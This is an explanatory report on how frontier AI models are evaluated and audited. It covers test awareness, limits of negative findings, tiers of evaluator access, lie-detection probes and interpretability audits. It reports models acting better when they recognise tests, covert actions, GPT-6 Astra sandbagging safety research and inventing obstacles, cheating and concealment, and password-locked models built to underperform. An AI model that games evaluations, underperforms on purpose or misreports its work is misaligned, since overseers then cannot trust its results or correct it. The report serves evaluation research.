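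But the rate depends heavily on the test. In the experiments in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models stayed below 5% in every condition. A low rate can also understate awareness, because a model may recognise a test without saying so. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of Mythos Preview's internal activity, which found unspoken awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for stated awareness.

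A model's awareness of being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this by editing the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed its remarks about being in a test, the rate of covert actions, which the model hides from its users or developers, rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such remarks, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, this is good evidence that thoughts about being tested made o3 behave better.

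A newer and more tentative result comes from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which tested two Anthropic models on a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%.

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found a gap in the other direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compares how well six models respect warnings they come across during a task, both in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

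The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain this. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions. A model that mistakes a warning for a planted, malicious instruction may ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen then experimented with telling models about the test. Saying only that it was a test made no significant difference, but naming the right or the wrong purpose changed success rates substantially, in opposite directions. The test and real situations were only approximately matched, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

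These findings are consistent with each other if a model that recognises a test tends to do what it thinks the test rewards. It will look better than it is when it guesses the test's purpose correctly, and may look worse when it guesses wrong. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) therefore recommends that evaluators analyse and report what models think a test is for, instead of an overall figure for how much test awareness they suppressed.

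### Why good behaviour counts for less

If a model recognises a safety test and guesses its purpose, good behaviour is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Suppose an unsafe model misbehaves in 60% of the tests it does not recognise and 10% of those it does, while a safe model misbehaves in 1% of either kind. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two equally likely runs one test, which the model recognises. Good behaviour lowers the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 48%, while bad behaviour raises it to about 91%.

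- If the model does not recognise the test and behaves well, the probability that it is safe rises from 50% to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.40) = 71%.
- If it recognises the test and behaves well, the probability rises only to 0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.90) = 52%.
- If it recognises the test and misbehaves anyway, the probability that it is unsafe rises to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%.

Good behaviour gives the evaluator almost no information in the second case because both kinds of model would usually behave well. The calculation assumes the model is trying to look good. If a model misreads the test, as some of OpenAI's models did, bad behaviour still shows what the model can do but may overstate how often it would do it.

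Evaluators usually try to keep models from recognising a test by making it more realistic. OpenAI built tests from failures it had observed in real use and found that models which improved on these tests also behaved more safely in practice. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that a set-up that convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next. An evaluator with access to a model's internals can also try to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested.

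### Deliberate underperformance

A model can also perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. On a test of dangerous abilities, this would make the model look safer than it is. Sandbagging differs from weak elicitation because a better prompt or a bigger budget may not help.

The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes an OpenAI report on a recent case. OpenAI's researchers noticed that during safety research, GPT-6 Astra abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. They then gave it matched coding tasks, presented either as safety research or as work on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the other.

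OpenAI's Marcus Williams saw no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that Astra treated the tasks as suspicious but avoided refusing openly. The gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful, which fits his explanation. Whatever the reason, the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment.

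An evaluator who saw only the 10% score would probably have concluded that Astra lacked the skill. Comparing matched tasks exposed the problem, but this works only if the evaluator guesses which difference in presentation affects the model's performance. If a model held back on both versions, both scores could be equally low. Further training on similar tasks can sometimes recover the missing performance, but it requires more access than most outside evaluators get.

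### What a negative finding can show

Suppose an evaluator runs a test n times and never sees the failure it is looking for. The true failure rate could still be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

with 95% confidence. After 50 clean runs the limit is about 6%, and it takes about 300 to bring it down to 1%. Even then, the limit applies only to further runs of the same test under the same conditions. "Not observed" describes those runs, whereas "absent" is a claim about every setting in which people might use the model, including those in which it does not think anyone is testing it.

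Apollo Research tested Claude Opus 4.6 before release. It found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model often mentioned that it was in a test. gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* quotes Apollo's view that it could not learn much about the model's alignment "without substantial further experiments".

A negative finding is more convincing if the evaluator can show that the test would have caught the problem. One way is to try the method on a model with a known fault. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to mark the cases in which it recognises a test, while suppressing any mention of this in its reasoning. A detection method that misses those cases is not good enough to rule out the same behaviour in other models.

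Experts disagree about how far today's negative findings can be trusted. Mallen told NPR that there is "pretty strong evidence" that current models do not game their tasks for very long-term goals. OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that developers are losing the ability to evaluate how models behave when they believe nobody is watching.

In its report on Sol, METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported the model's cheating and concealment, since this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse behaviour. But Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, so catching it is only weak evidence that OpenAI would catch something subtler. METR says it might become more concerned if a later model shows far fewer faults, because that model may have learned to evade detection. METR thinks that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a conventional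 test before release does not provide.

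## How much access does an evaluator need?

An evaluator can have deep access in one respect and almost none in another. A team might be able to inspect a model's internal activity but have only four days to do it, or spend months reading internal documents without running the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats access to the model, information about it, and time as separate quantities. Computing power also limits how many tests an evaluator can run.

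### Access to the model

With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model prompts and reads its outputs. The narrowest form is using the finished product with its filters on, as a customer would. Charnock and colleagues also count broader forms of access as black-box: earlier checkpoints, versions without training to refuse harmful requests, the option to switch off filters, and the model's written reasoning. These let an evaluator measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards, and the reasoning helps to tell a refusal from a lack of ability. But evaluators can try only a tiny share of possible prompts, so black-box tests are unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a specific trigger sets off.

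Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator may see the probabilities the model gives to possible next words, some of its internal activity, and the filters' responses. They may also train the model further on their own data.

Word probabilities can save a great deal of sampling. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator needs about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly by multiplying the probability of each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

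P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

This works well for a multiple-choice answer but is less useful for a long one, because the model could word the same dangerous information in thousands of other ways.

Further training shows what the model could do for someone able to retrain it. That matters most when the developer publishes the weights or sells retraining as a service.

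White-box access covers all of the model's internal activity and its gradients, which show how the output would change if numbers inside the model changed slightly. Evaluators can train the model further, choosing what the training rewards, and can test the filters separately from the model. They can search directly for internal changes that bring out hidden behaviour instead of guessing prompts. Many interpretability methods need this access. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its benefits came from models with published weights. Goodfire's planned work at OpenAI could begin to provide evidence from a closed model.

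### Information about the model and the company

No test of the model can answer questions about the developer's conduct. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information: the training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own tests, and the safeguards. For each, they distinguish minimal, substantial and comprehensive disclosure.

Minimal disclosure of the developer's own tests is a yes-or-no assurance. OpenAI once gave METR such an assurance, saying that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Substantial disclosure adds the methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals. Comprehensive disclosure includes full reports and transcripts, which an evaluator usually needs to tell whether a test was badly designed or the developer reported only results with the safeguards on.

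Evaluators can also use information from the developer to decide what to test. If a developer estimates how much dangerous biology material got past its training-data filters, an evaluator knows which abilities to look for. Evaluators can interview staff to find out whether they follow the written release procedure.

An evaluator also needs to know which models a developer has. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer keeps many versions at once, including research models and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. Even with complete access to the main product's weights, an evaluator could correctly find that product safe without learning that a riskier version is running elsewhere in the company.

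### Time and computing power

According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators given three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and lack time to design new ones, build suitable agent software or rerun tests that failed. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Longer evaluations require more support from the developer's staff and may delay the release, and the version tested may no longer match the one released.

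Charnock and colleagues combine these quantities into three access levels. Level 1 provides black-box access and mostly minimal information, level 2 adds grey-box access and more detailed information, and level 3 adds white-box access and comprehensive information. Even level 1 includes at least 20 business days, far more than the four days SecureBio had with GPT-6 Astra.

Computing power limits how precise the results can be. To tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one on its 32-step network, AISI would need 42 runs of each version, and those runs could use up to 8.4 billion tokens. Brundage and colleagues want developers to give auditors enough computing power for repeated tests and generous request limits.

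More of one resource can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, access to word probabilities saves an evaluator time by reducing the number of runs needed. But Charnock and colleagues doubt that this works in general. They expect a backdoor to be very hard to find from outputs alone, even for an evaluator who has the full training data.

### An experiment on access, data and computing power

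*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures these trade-offs in three simulated audits. In each, the researchers trained a probe, a small neural network that takes whatever the auditor can see and produces a verdict. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries or transcripts it received, and how many parameters (adjustable numbers) it had, as a stand-in for the auditor's computing power. They ran each combination 64 times to separate real effects from chance.

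In the first audit, the probe had to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference between its average predictions for two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group A − average prediction for group B|

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of various sizes and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03.

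This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, and looking inside the model does little to make up for a sample that is too small. If an auditor splits n queries evenly between the two groups and simply compares their averages, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√n when both averages are near 50%. The standard error is therefore 0.32 with 10 queries and 0.10 with 100.

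The second audit concerned a dishonest developer who answers a query with the model's response to a different input. The researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers and replaced some responses with the response to a similar input that had received the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They then tested whether the probe could identify the false responses.

Goyal and colleagues scored it by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". This is the probability that the probe finds a random false response more suspicious than a random genuine one, with ties counting as half:

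AUROC = P(false scores higher than genuine) + ½ × P(equal scores)

This is the scale on which Li and colleagues scored how well models recognise tests, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When the probe had access only to the classifier's yes-or-no predictions, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. A "yes" alone does not show which input produced it. Access to the classifier's raw score added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added another 0.05, probably because that layer retains the most information about the input. The middle layer added almost nothing. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier.

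These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although that average includes probes with a single query per classifier. The simulated developer also handed over the true internal activity for the swapped input. A real developer might fabricate that activity too. This would be harder to do convincingly, but the experiment did not test it.

### Detecting lies in language models

The third audit used four language models with published weights: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. In each transcript, a user asks whether a statement is true, and the model has standing instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model had instructions to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the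 instructions.

The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the probe sees | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Summary of the word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

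The average score was 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it rose to 0.98, and adding deeper layers then helped little. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035, and logistic regression, a simple statistical model, did about as well as the neural networks.

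The averages combine models with very different results. For Qwen, 100 transcripts with one hidden layer scored 0.98, while 3,000 transcripts without it scored 0.88. For Mistral, the same comparison gave 0.85 with the layer and 0.88 without it. An access rule based on tests of one model could therefore require too much or too little access to another.

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 can produce many false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, which is consistent with an AUROC of about 0.98 if the scores for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. If one reply in 100 is a lie, then among 10,000 replies the detector flags 90 lies and 495 honest replies, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

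Goyal and colleagues found that the probes did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in the training data. With full access and the most data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new kind, the model denied knowing an answer when the user had stated a harmful purpose. In another, the model gave a different answer from the one it gave under neutral conditions, and the Llama probe scored 0.49 on these lies, no better than guessing. The probes did better on a game in which the model claimed the opposite of its established description of itself.

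More transcripts slightly lowered the scores on new kinds of lie when the probe had access to hidden layers. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise instructions to deceive, which leave traces in a model's internal activity. That would explain why the scores fell least for Llama on the game, where the model can also be instructed to lie. Probes with full access still scored higher than probes with only the text wherever the researchers report both scores. But for the changed answers, the Llama and Mistral probes did best with word probabilities and no hidden layers.

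An evaluator should distrust a lie detector that has been accurate only on the kind of lie it was trained on. The lies that matter most in a safety test are those the model tells without being instructed to, and these are also the hardest to collect as training examples.

The first two audits used tiny classifiers with five inputs, which may behave very differently from a language model. The third used full-sized language models but covered only one task, with benchmark data and published weights. The scores are also minimum estimates, since a better method might score higher with the same access.

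Even so, the experiments help show when one resource can replace another. Data was a good substitute for access in the fairness audit, a partial one in lie detection, and no substitute in the second audit when the probe had only yes-or-no predictions to work from. Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should set access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. This is sensible, although three tasks are far too few to determine the amounts.

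### What an auditor still takes on trust

The experiments measure how well an auditor can answer a narrow question. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence a whole audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor has to assume. The costs are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | What the auditor assumes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
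| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months with one system's outputs, word probabilities and some internal information | The company's statements are largely true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months or more, with grey-box access, logs, documents and interviews | The areas sampled are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years, with white-box access to all models and authority to examine anything | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
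| 4: very high | Continuous checks, including tamper-evident records and short-notice inspections | Nobody has an entirely new method of evasion, and the cryptography has no unknown flaw | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit can find dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, or obvious gaps between a developer's policy and its documents, but it cannot detect deliberate concealment. At level 2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. This can expose carelessness and selective reporting, but auditors could still miss a secret training run.

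Level 3 would require an account of the developer's computing power complete enough to rule out large secret training runs. This is technically difficult, and the records would need cryptographic proof that they match what the computers did. The auditors would also need continuous automated monitoring and thorough interpretability research on the developer's models. Level 3 also faces institutional obstacles, because it needs several accredited auditors whom the developer does not pay and an oversight body that reads their unredacted reports.

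Level 4 has to work even against a company that takes every opportunity to cheat. Auditors would verify the chips themselves and destroy samples to look for tampering. Separate teams would repeat the work, and governments would probably have to take part. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. In January 2026, they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027 if large investments began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

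The levels draw on practice in fields such as finance, aviation and arms control. They make clear what an audit leaves unverified, but no experiment has shown how many more faults auditors find at level 2 than at level 1.

### Why developers resist

Developers worry most about losing trade secrets. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, and details of the training data could help a competitor copy the model. Evaluators who work for several developers may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. These concerns have some merit, but Goyal and colleagues note that people have already used ordinary API access to work out characteristics of models, extract training data and train imitations. The risk of giving an evaluator access should therefore be judged by how much it adds to the risks that come from customers.

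Stealing the weights would be more serious, because a thief could run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists theft among seven security risks of outside access. The others are reconstruction of a model's capabilities, tampering, bypassed safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that continues longer than it should. The report comes from a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence think tank, and had support from Google, which has an interest in how much access developers must give.

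Some risks also affect people outside the company. Training data and usage records can contain personal information, and privacy law limits who may see some datasets. A version of the model that refuses nothing could help a malicious evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's login, carry out a cyberattack.

Finally, giving evaluators access takes up the time of staff who may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues add that a developer may not have staff experienced in setting up the necessary protections.

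### Secure access and what it leaves unsolved

Remote analysis keeps the weights on the developer's servers. The evaluator sends requests through an interface that returns outputs, word probabilities or selected internal activity. This makes the model much harder to copy, but the returned data can still reveal parts of its design. The evaluator also has to trust that the server is running the right model and returning its real responses. In Goyal and colleagues' second audit, a small-scale example of this problem, a probe with access only to predictions could not detect the deception. If the developer can watch the tests, it may also learn the questions and train later models on them.

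A secure enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor, could run the evaluator's test on the developer's model without either party seeing the other's confidential material. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which makes software for private data analysis, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues say that all parties have to be online at the same time, and that privacy tools need to become more efficient before they can handle large models reliably.

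A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. It could confirm that a reported test score was calculated correctly, but not that the test was well designed.

A secure room is often more practical for documents and logs. Evaluators work at the developer's offices or on devices that the developer monitors, so they cannot easily take files away. Companies planning a merger use similar "clean rooms", along with "clean teams" who see confidential material but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. These arrangements cannot stop people from remembering what they read. Giving each evaluator only part of the material limits what any one person can leak, but it may also prevent evaluators from connecting two pieces of evidence.

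A secure room also does not guarantee access to everything inside the company. Goyal and colleagues point out that METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the Hugging Face break-in but could not query the main model involved.

Contracts can impose confidentiality duties and liability for leaks, and can require that accounts expire when the work ends. Records of who opened which file make a leak easier to trace. These measures discourage misuse, but they cannot recover stolen weights. Standard contracts and a dedicated contact person at the developer would save some staff time, though a thorough evaluation can still delay a release.

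Charnock and colleagues believe that these protections put their level 2, with grey-box access, "clearly within reach". Developers have already provided many parts of it on separate occasions, including word probabilities, further training on outsiders' data, and details of their filters for the British and American government institutes, so the claim is plausible for technical access. It is less convincing on time, because level 2 also includes at least 20 business days, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given evaluators more than that. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but do not estimate how often leaks happen, so a developer worried about leaks has little evidence to change its mind.

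## What can interpretability add to tests of behaviour?

A test of behaviour records what a model does, but two models can do the same thing for different reasons. A wrong answer may come from a model that cannot solve the problem or from one that is deliberately underperforming. Researchers use interpretability methods to look for the difference in the model's internal computations. In experiments where researchers knew what a model was hiding, these methods sometimes gave evidence of it when the outputs did not, but researchers usually learned more from well-designed prompts.

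When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations. Llama 3.3 70B, a Meta model with published weights that appears in many of the experiments below, has 80 layers, each with 8,192 activations per token. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning, but many concepts seem to correspond to a direction, a weighted combination of activations. Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering all rely on this correspondence.

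### Linear probes

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results, and flags the text if the total is above a threshold t:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ, flag if score > t

If two activations are 0.9 and 0.4 and their weights are 2 and −1, the score is 1.4, so a threshold of 1 would flag the text.

An evaluator needs activations from labelled examples to find a probe's weights. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, built deception probes by telling a model to pretend to be an honest or a dishonest character and then giving it a true or false statement. A trained probe scores every token with almost no extra computation.

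The main danger is that a probe detects whatever separates its training examples, which may not be the property the evaluator meant to measure. Taylor and colleagues' deception probes also fired on double negatives and on repeated multiple-choice options. The lie detectors that Goyal and colleagues tested did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of lie. The threshold for flagging a model can also mislead evaluators. One harmless model looked suspicious until Taylor and colleagues compared its scores with those from a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain certain information, not that the model uses it.

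### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can find only what the evaluator thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many candidate concepts, called features, without any labels. It rebuilds the full list of activations, a, from a few features at a time:

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is the direction of one feature, each f is its strength, and b is a constant. For any one token, most of the strengths are zero. Training minimises

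‖a − â‖² + λ(|f₁| + |f₂| + |f₃| + …)

where â is the rebuilt version of a. The first part penalises errors in the rebuilding, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance between them.

Training an autoencoder takes white-box access and a very large number of activations, so researchers often reuse a published one, such as Goodfire's for Llama 3.3 70B. People or language models then label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

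The result is a long list of features, many of them active almost everywhere. To pick out the informative ones, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, ranked them by

score = average strength on the chosen tokens × log(1 ÷ share of all tokens on which the feature is active)

With natural logarithms, this multiplies a feature's strength by 0.7 if the feature is active on half of all tokens, and by 9.2 if it is active on one token in 10,000.

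An autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations exactly, and a concept in the part it misses has no feature. The features' labels are guesses based on examples. Even a correct label may not help an investigator find a problem. In *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), an AI investigator examined a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing the expected test answers into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

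### Steering

Steering tests whether a direction affects what the model does. The evaluator first finds a direction, for example by subtracting average activations on dishonest prompts from those on honest ones, and then adds it while the model is running:

v = average a (honest) − average a (dishonest)

a′ = a + αv

A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The evaluator needs permission to change the activations as well as read them, but this method gives evidence about causes, which a probe cannot provide.

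A large change to a model's activations can push it into a state that never occurs in ordinary use, and its behaviour there may be an artefact. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour. Evaluators can guard against this by adding a random direction of the same size and checking that it does not have the same effect. When Cywiński and colleagues added random noise to models that were keeping a secret, it did little except make the replies less coherent, though some of those replies contained clues to the secret.

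### Tracing an output to its components

Each layer of a language model adds its result to a running total, and the final total determines a score for every possible next token. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each component added directly to a given token's score. A component can also affect the score indirectly by changing what later layers add.

Activation patching captures both effects. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one detail and lead to different answers, copies one component's activations from the first run into the second, and measures how far this restores the first answer:

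share restored = (patched score − second score) ÷ (first score − second score)

If the first answer scores 8 in the first run, 2 in the second, and 6.5 in the second run with the copied activations, the component accounts for 75% of the difference.

Tracing a behaviour to components inside a model takes many runs and well-matched pairs of prompts, and the explanation may hold only for those prompts. When the researcher disables one component, others can compensate, so an important component may look unimportant.

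The logit lens, which takes less computation, converts the running total at a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. Cywiński and colleagues applied it to a model they had trained to act as if its user were a woman while denying that it knew the user's gender. In some hand-picked examples, the lens produced words connected with women from the middle layers during the denial.

### A game with a hidden objective

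In most models nobody knows what there is to find, so it is hard to tell whether a method works. Auditing games avoid this problem by having one team train a behaviour into a model and other teams try to discover it without being told what it is.

In 2025, Marks and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a model to exploit flaws in how training rewards answers and to hide that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. Goyal and colleagues report that the teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed.

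This is weak evidence that the access made the difference, because only one team went without it. Even if all four teams had been equally likely to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that the one that failed would be the API team. The game also doesn't show how much the weights helped compared with the training data, since teams got either both or neither.

In a later experiment, reported in Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), an AI agent played the same game with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, often failing because it fixed on an early guess. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to the agent's success. Anthropic had used this game to develop the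 agent, so the rates may be too high, and agents sometimes fail in ways that people would not. Still, the result suggests that an evaluator with the weights but no training data should not expect to do as well as the human teams did.

### A game about deliberate underperformance

Taylor and colleagues, from UK AISI, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the task harder by including harmless models that looked suspicious. A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a password:

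- Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the answers of a much smaller model on many kinds of test.
- Oak, built from the same model, underperformed only on break-in challenges. Its password was the indentation of the text that described its tools.

Of the harmless models, Baobab overused double negatives and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of a small model with extra layers that did nothing.

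A "blue team" of the same size had 160 person-hours to identify the underperformers from transcripts, prompts and deception probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It thought each harmless model was more than 90% likely to be underperforming, even Yew, whose original it had for comparison. It put Cedar at 25% and recommended it as the only model fit for release. The rules rewarded confident answers, so the team probably exaggerated these figures, but its ranking was still badly wrong.

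The probes would have led to better predictions. Cedar's deception scores were high across many tests, more consistently than any other model's. But the team could not be sure what the probes were measuring, and relied mainly on transcripts and prompts. Its checks at least showed that the probe for Oak did not work, because the deception score did not rise when the team told Oak to underperform.

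The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. For each test it had time for, it trained the model on a single correct answer from a stronger model and measured the improvement. Its estimate for Cedar rose from 25% to 96%. It stopped suspecting Maple but became unsure about Oak. It ended with two of five correct.

Training on one example was better at removing underperformance than at proving it. The team had no time during the game to train Oak on break-in challenges. When the researchers did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas the password raised it by only 13. Training therefore brought out the hidden ability but exaggerated how much Oak had been holding back. It also raised Baobab's score on a hard science test by 10 points, which the team took as a sign that Baobab was deliberately underperforming.

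The game had only one blue team and five models, which is too few to estimate how often any method works. The red team also could not train its models to evade the probes. A developer or model that tried to evade them might succeed.

### Do simpler methods do as well?

Reading a model's outputs may be enough to identify a harmful model that does not try to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work, but did not train them to conceal it. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of these models and for two harmless ones. A researcher who reviewed the results identified all five correctly within two hours, without interpretability tools. The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Averaging obscured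 the evidence against the other two, which was in individual transcripts.

Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a secret (a word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while refusing to reveal it, then had a weaker model guess the secret. On ordinary prompts, information from the logit lens or a sparse autoencoder generally improved the guesses. The same methods mostly did not help when applied to the original model, before it learned the secret, so the improvement came from traces of the secret in the trained model.

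When the researchers asked for the secret directly, prompting tricks worked better than internal methods. They wrote the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model complete it, or they had the model write the user's next message. These tricks succeeded more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the user's gender, though not for the secret word. This was partly because a model can refuse to answer without using its secret, so the secret may leave no trace in the activations for internal methods to find.

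In a broader comparison, Sheshadri and colleagues trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation. They used two ways of instilling each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it, which gave 56 models. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was given different sets of tools. It questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for every model and set of tools.

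| Tool in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Plain text for the model to continue, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three prompting tools did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the investigator seldom used them well.

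Internal methods helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. For these models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the best prompting tool reached 86.6%. With the stronger training against confessing, internal tools lowered the average by about 3.5 points. The most useful internal tools were steering towards confession and "activation oracles", which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

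An evaluator may need special permission even for the prompting tools. Cywiński and colleagues note that ordinary API access does not usually let users have the model continue the user's message. But a developer can allow this without handing over the weights, so it would be a small concession.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Developers have begun to use interpretability methods on their own unreleased models, most visibly to study whether a model recognises when it is being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, could not rule out that test awareness partly explained the model's low rate of deception. Anthropic had the access to investigate further, and its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* devotes about 25 pages to the model's internals.

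Anthropic's researchers compared the model's features at different points in training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that features for concepts such as "fake or suspicious content" had grown stronger, and that they became active when the model read emails designed to tempt it into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these features by steering, the model mentioned being tested much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test, though suppressing a feature may have other effects too.

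*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing the model's test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic gives two possible explanations, which makes the result hard to interpret. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than in tests. Or checking whether it is being tested may be part of how the model recognises misuse anywhere, in which case suppression removed a defence that it would have in real use.

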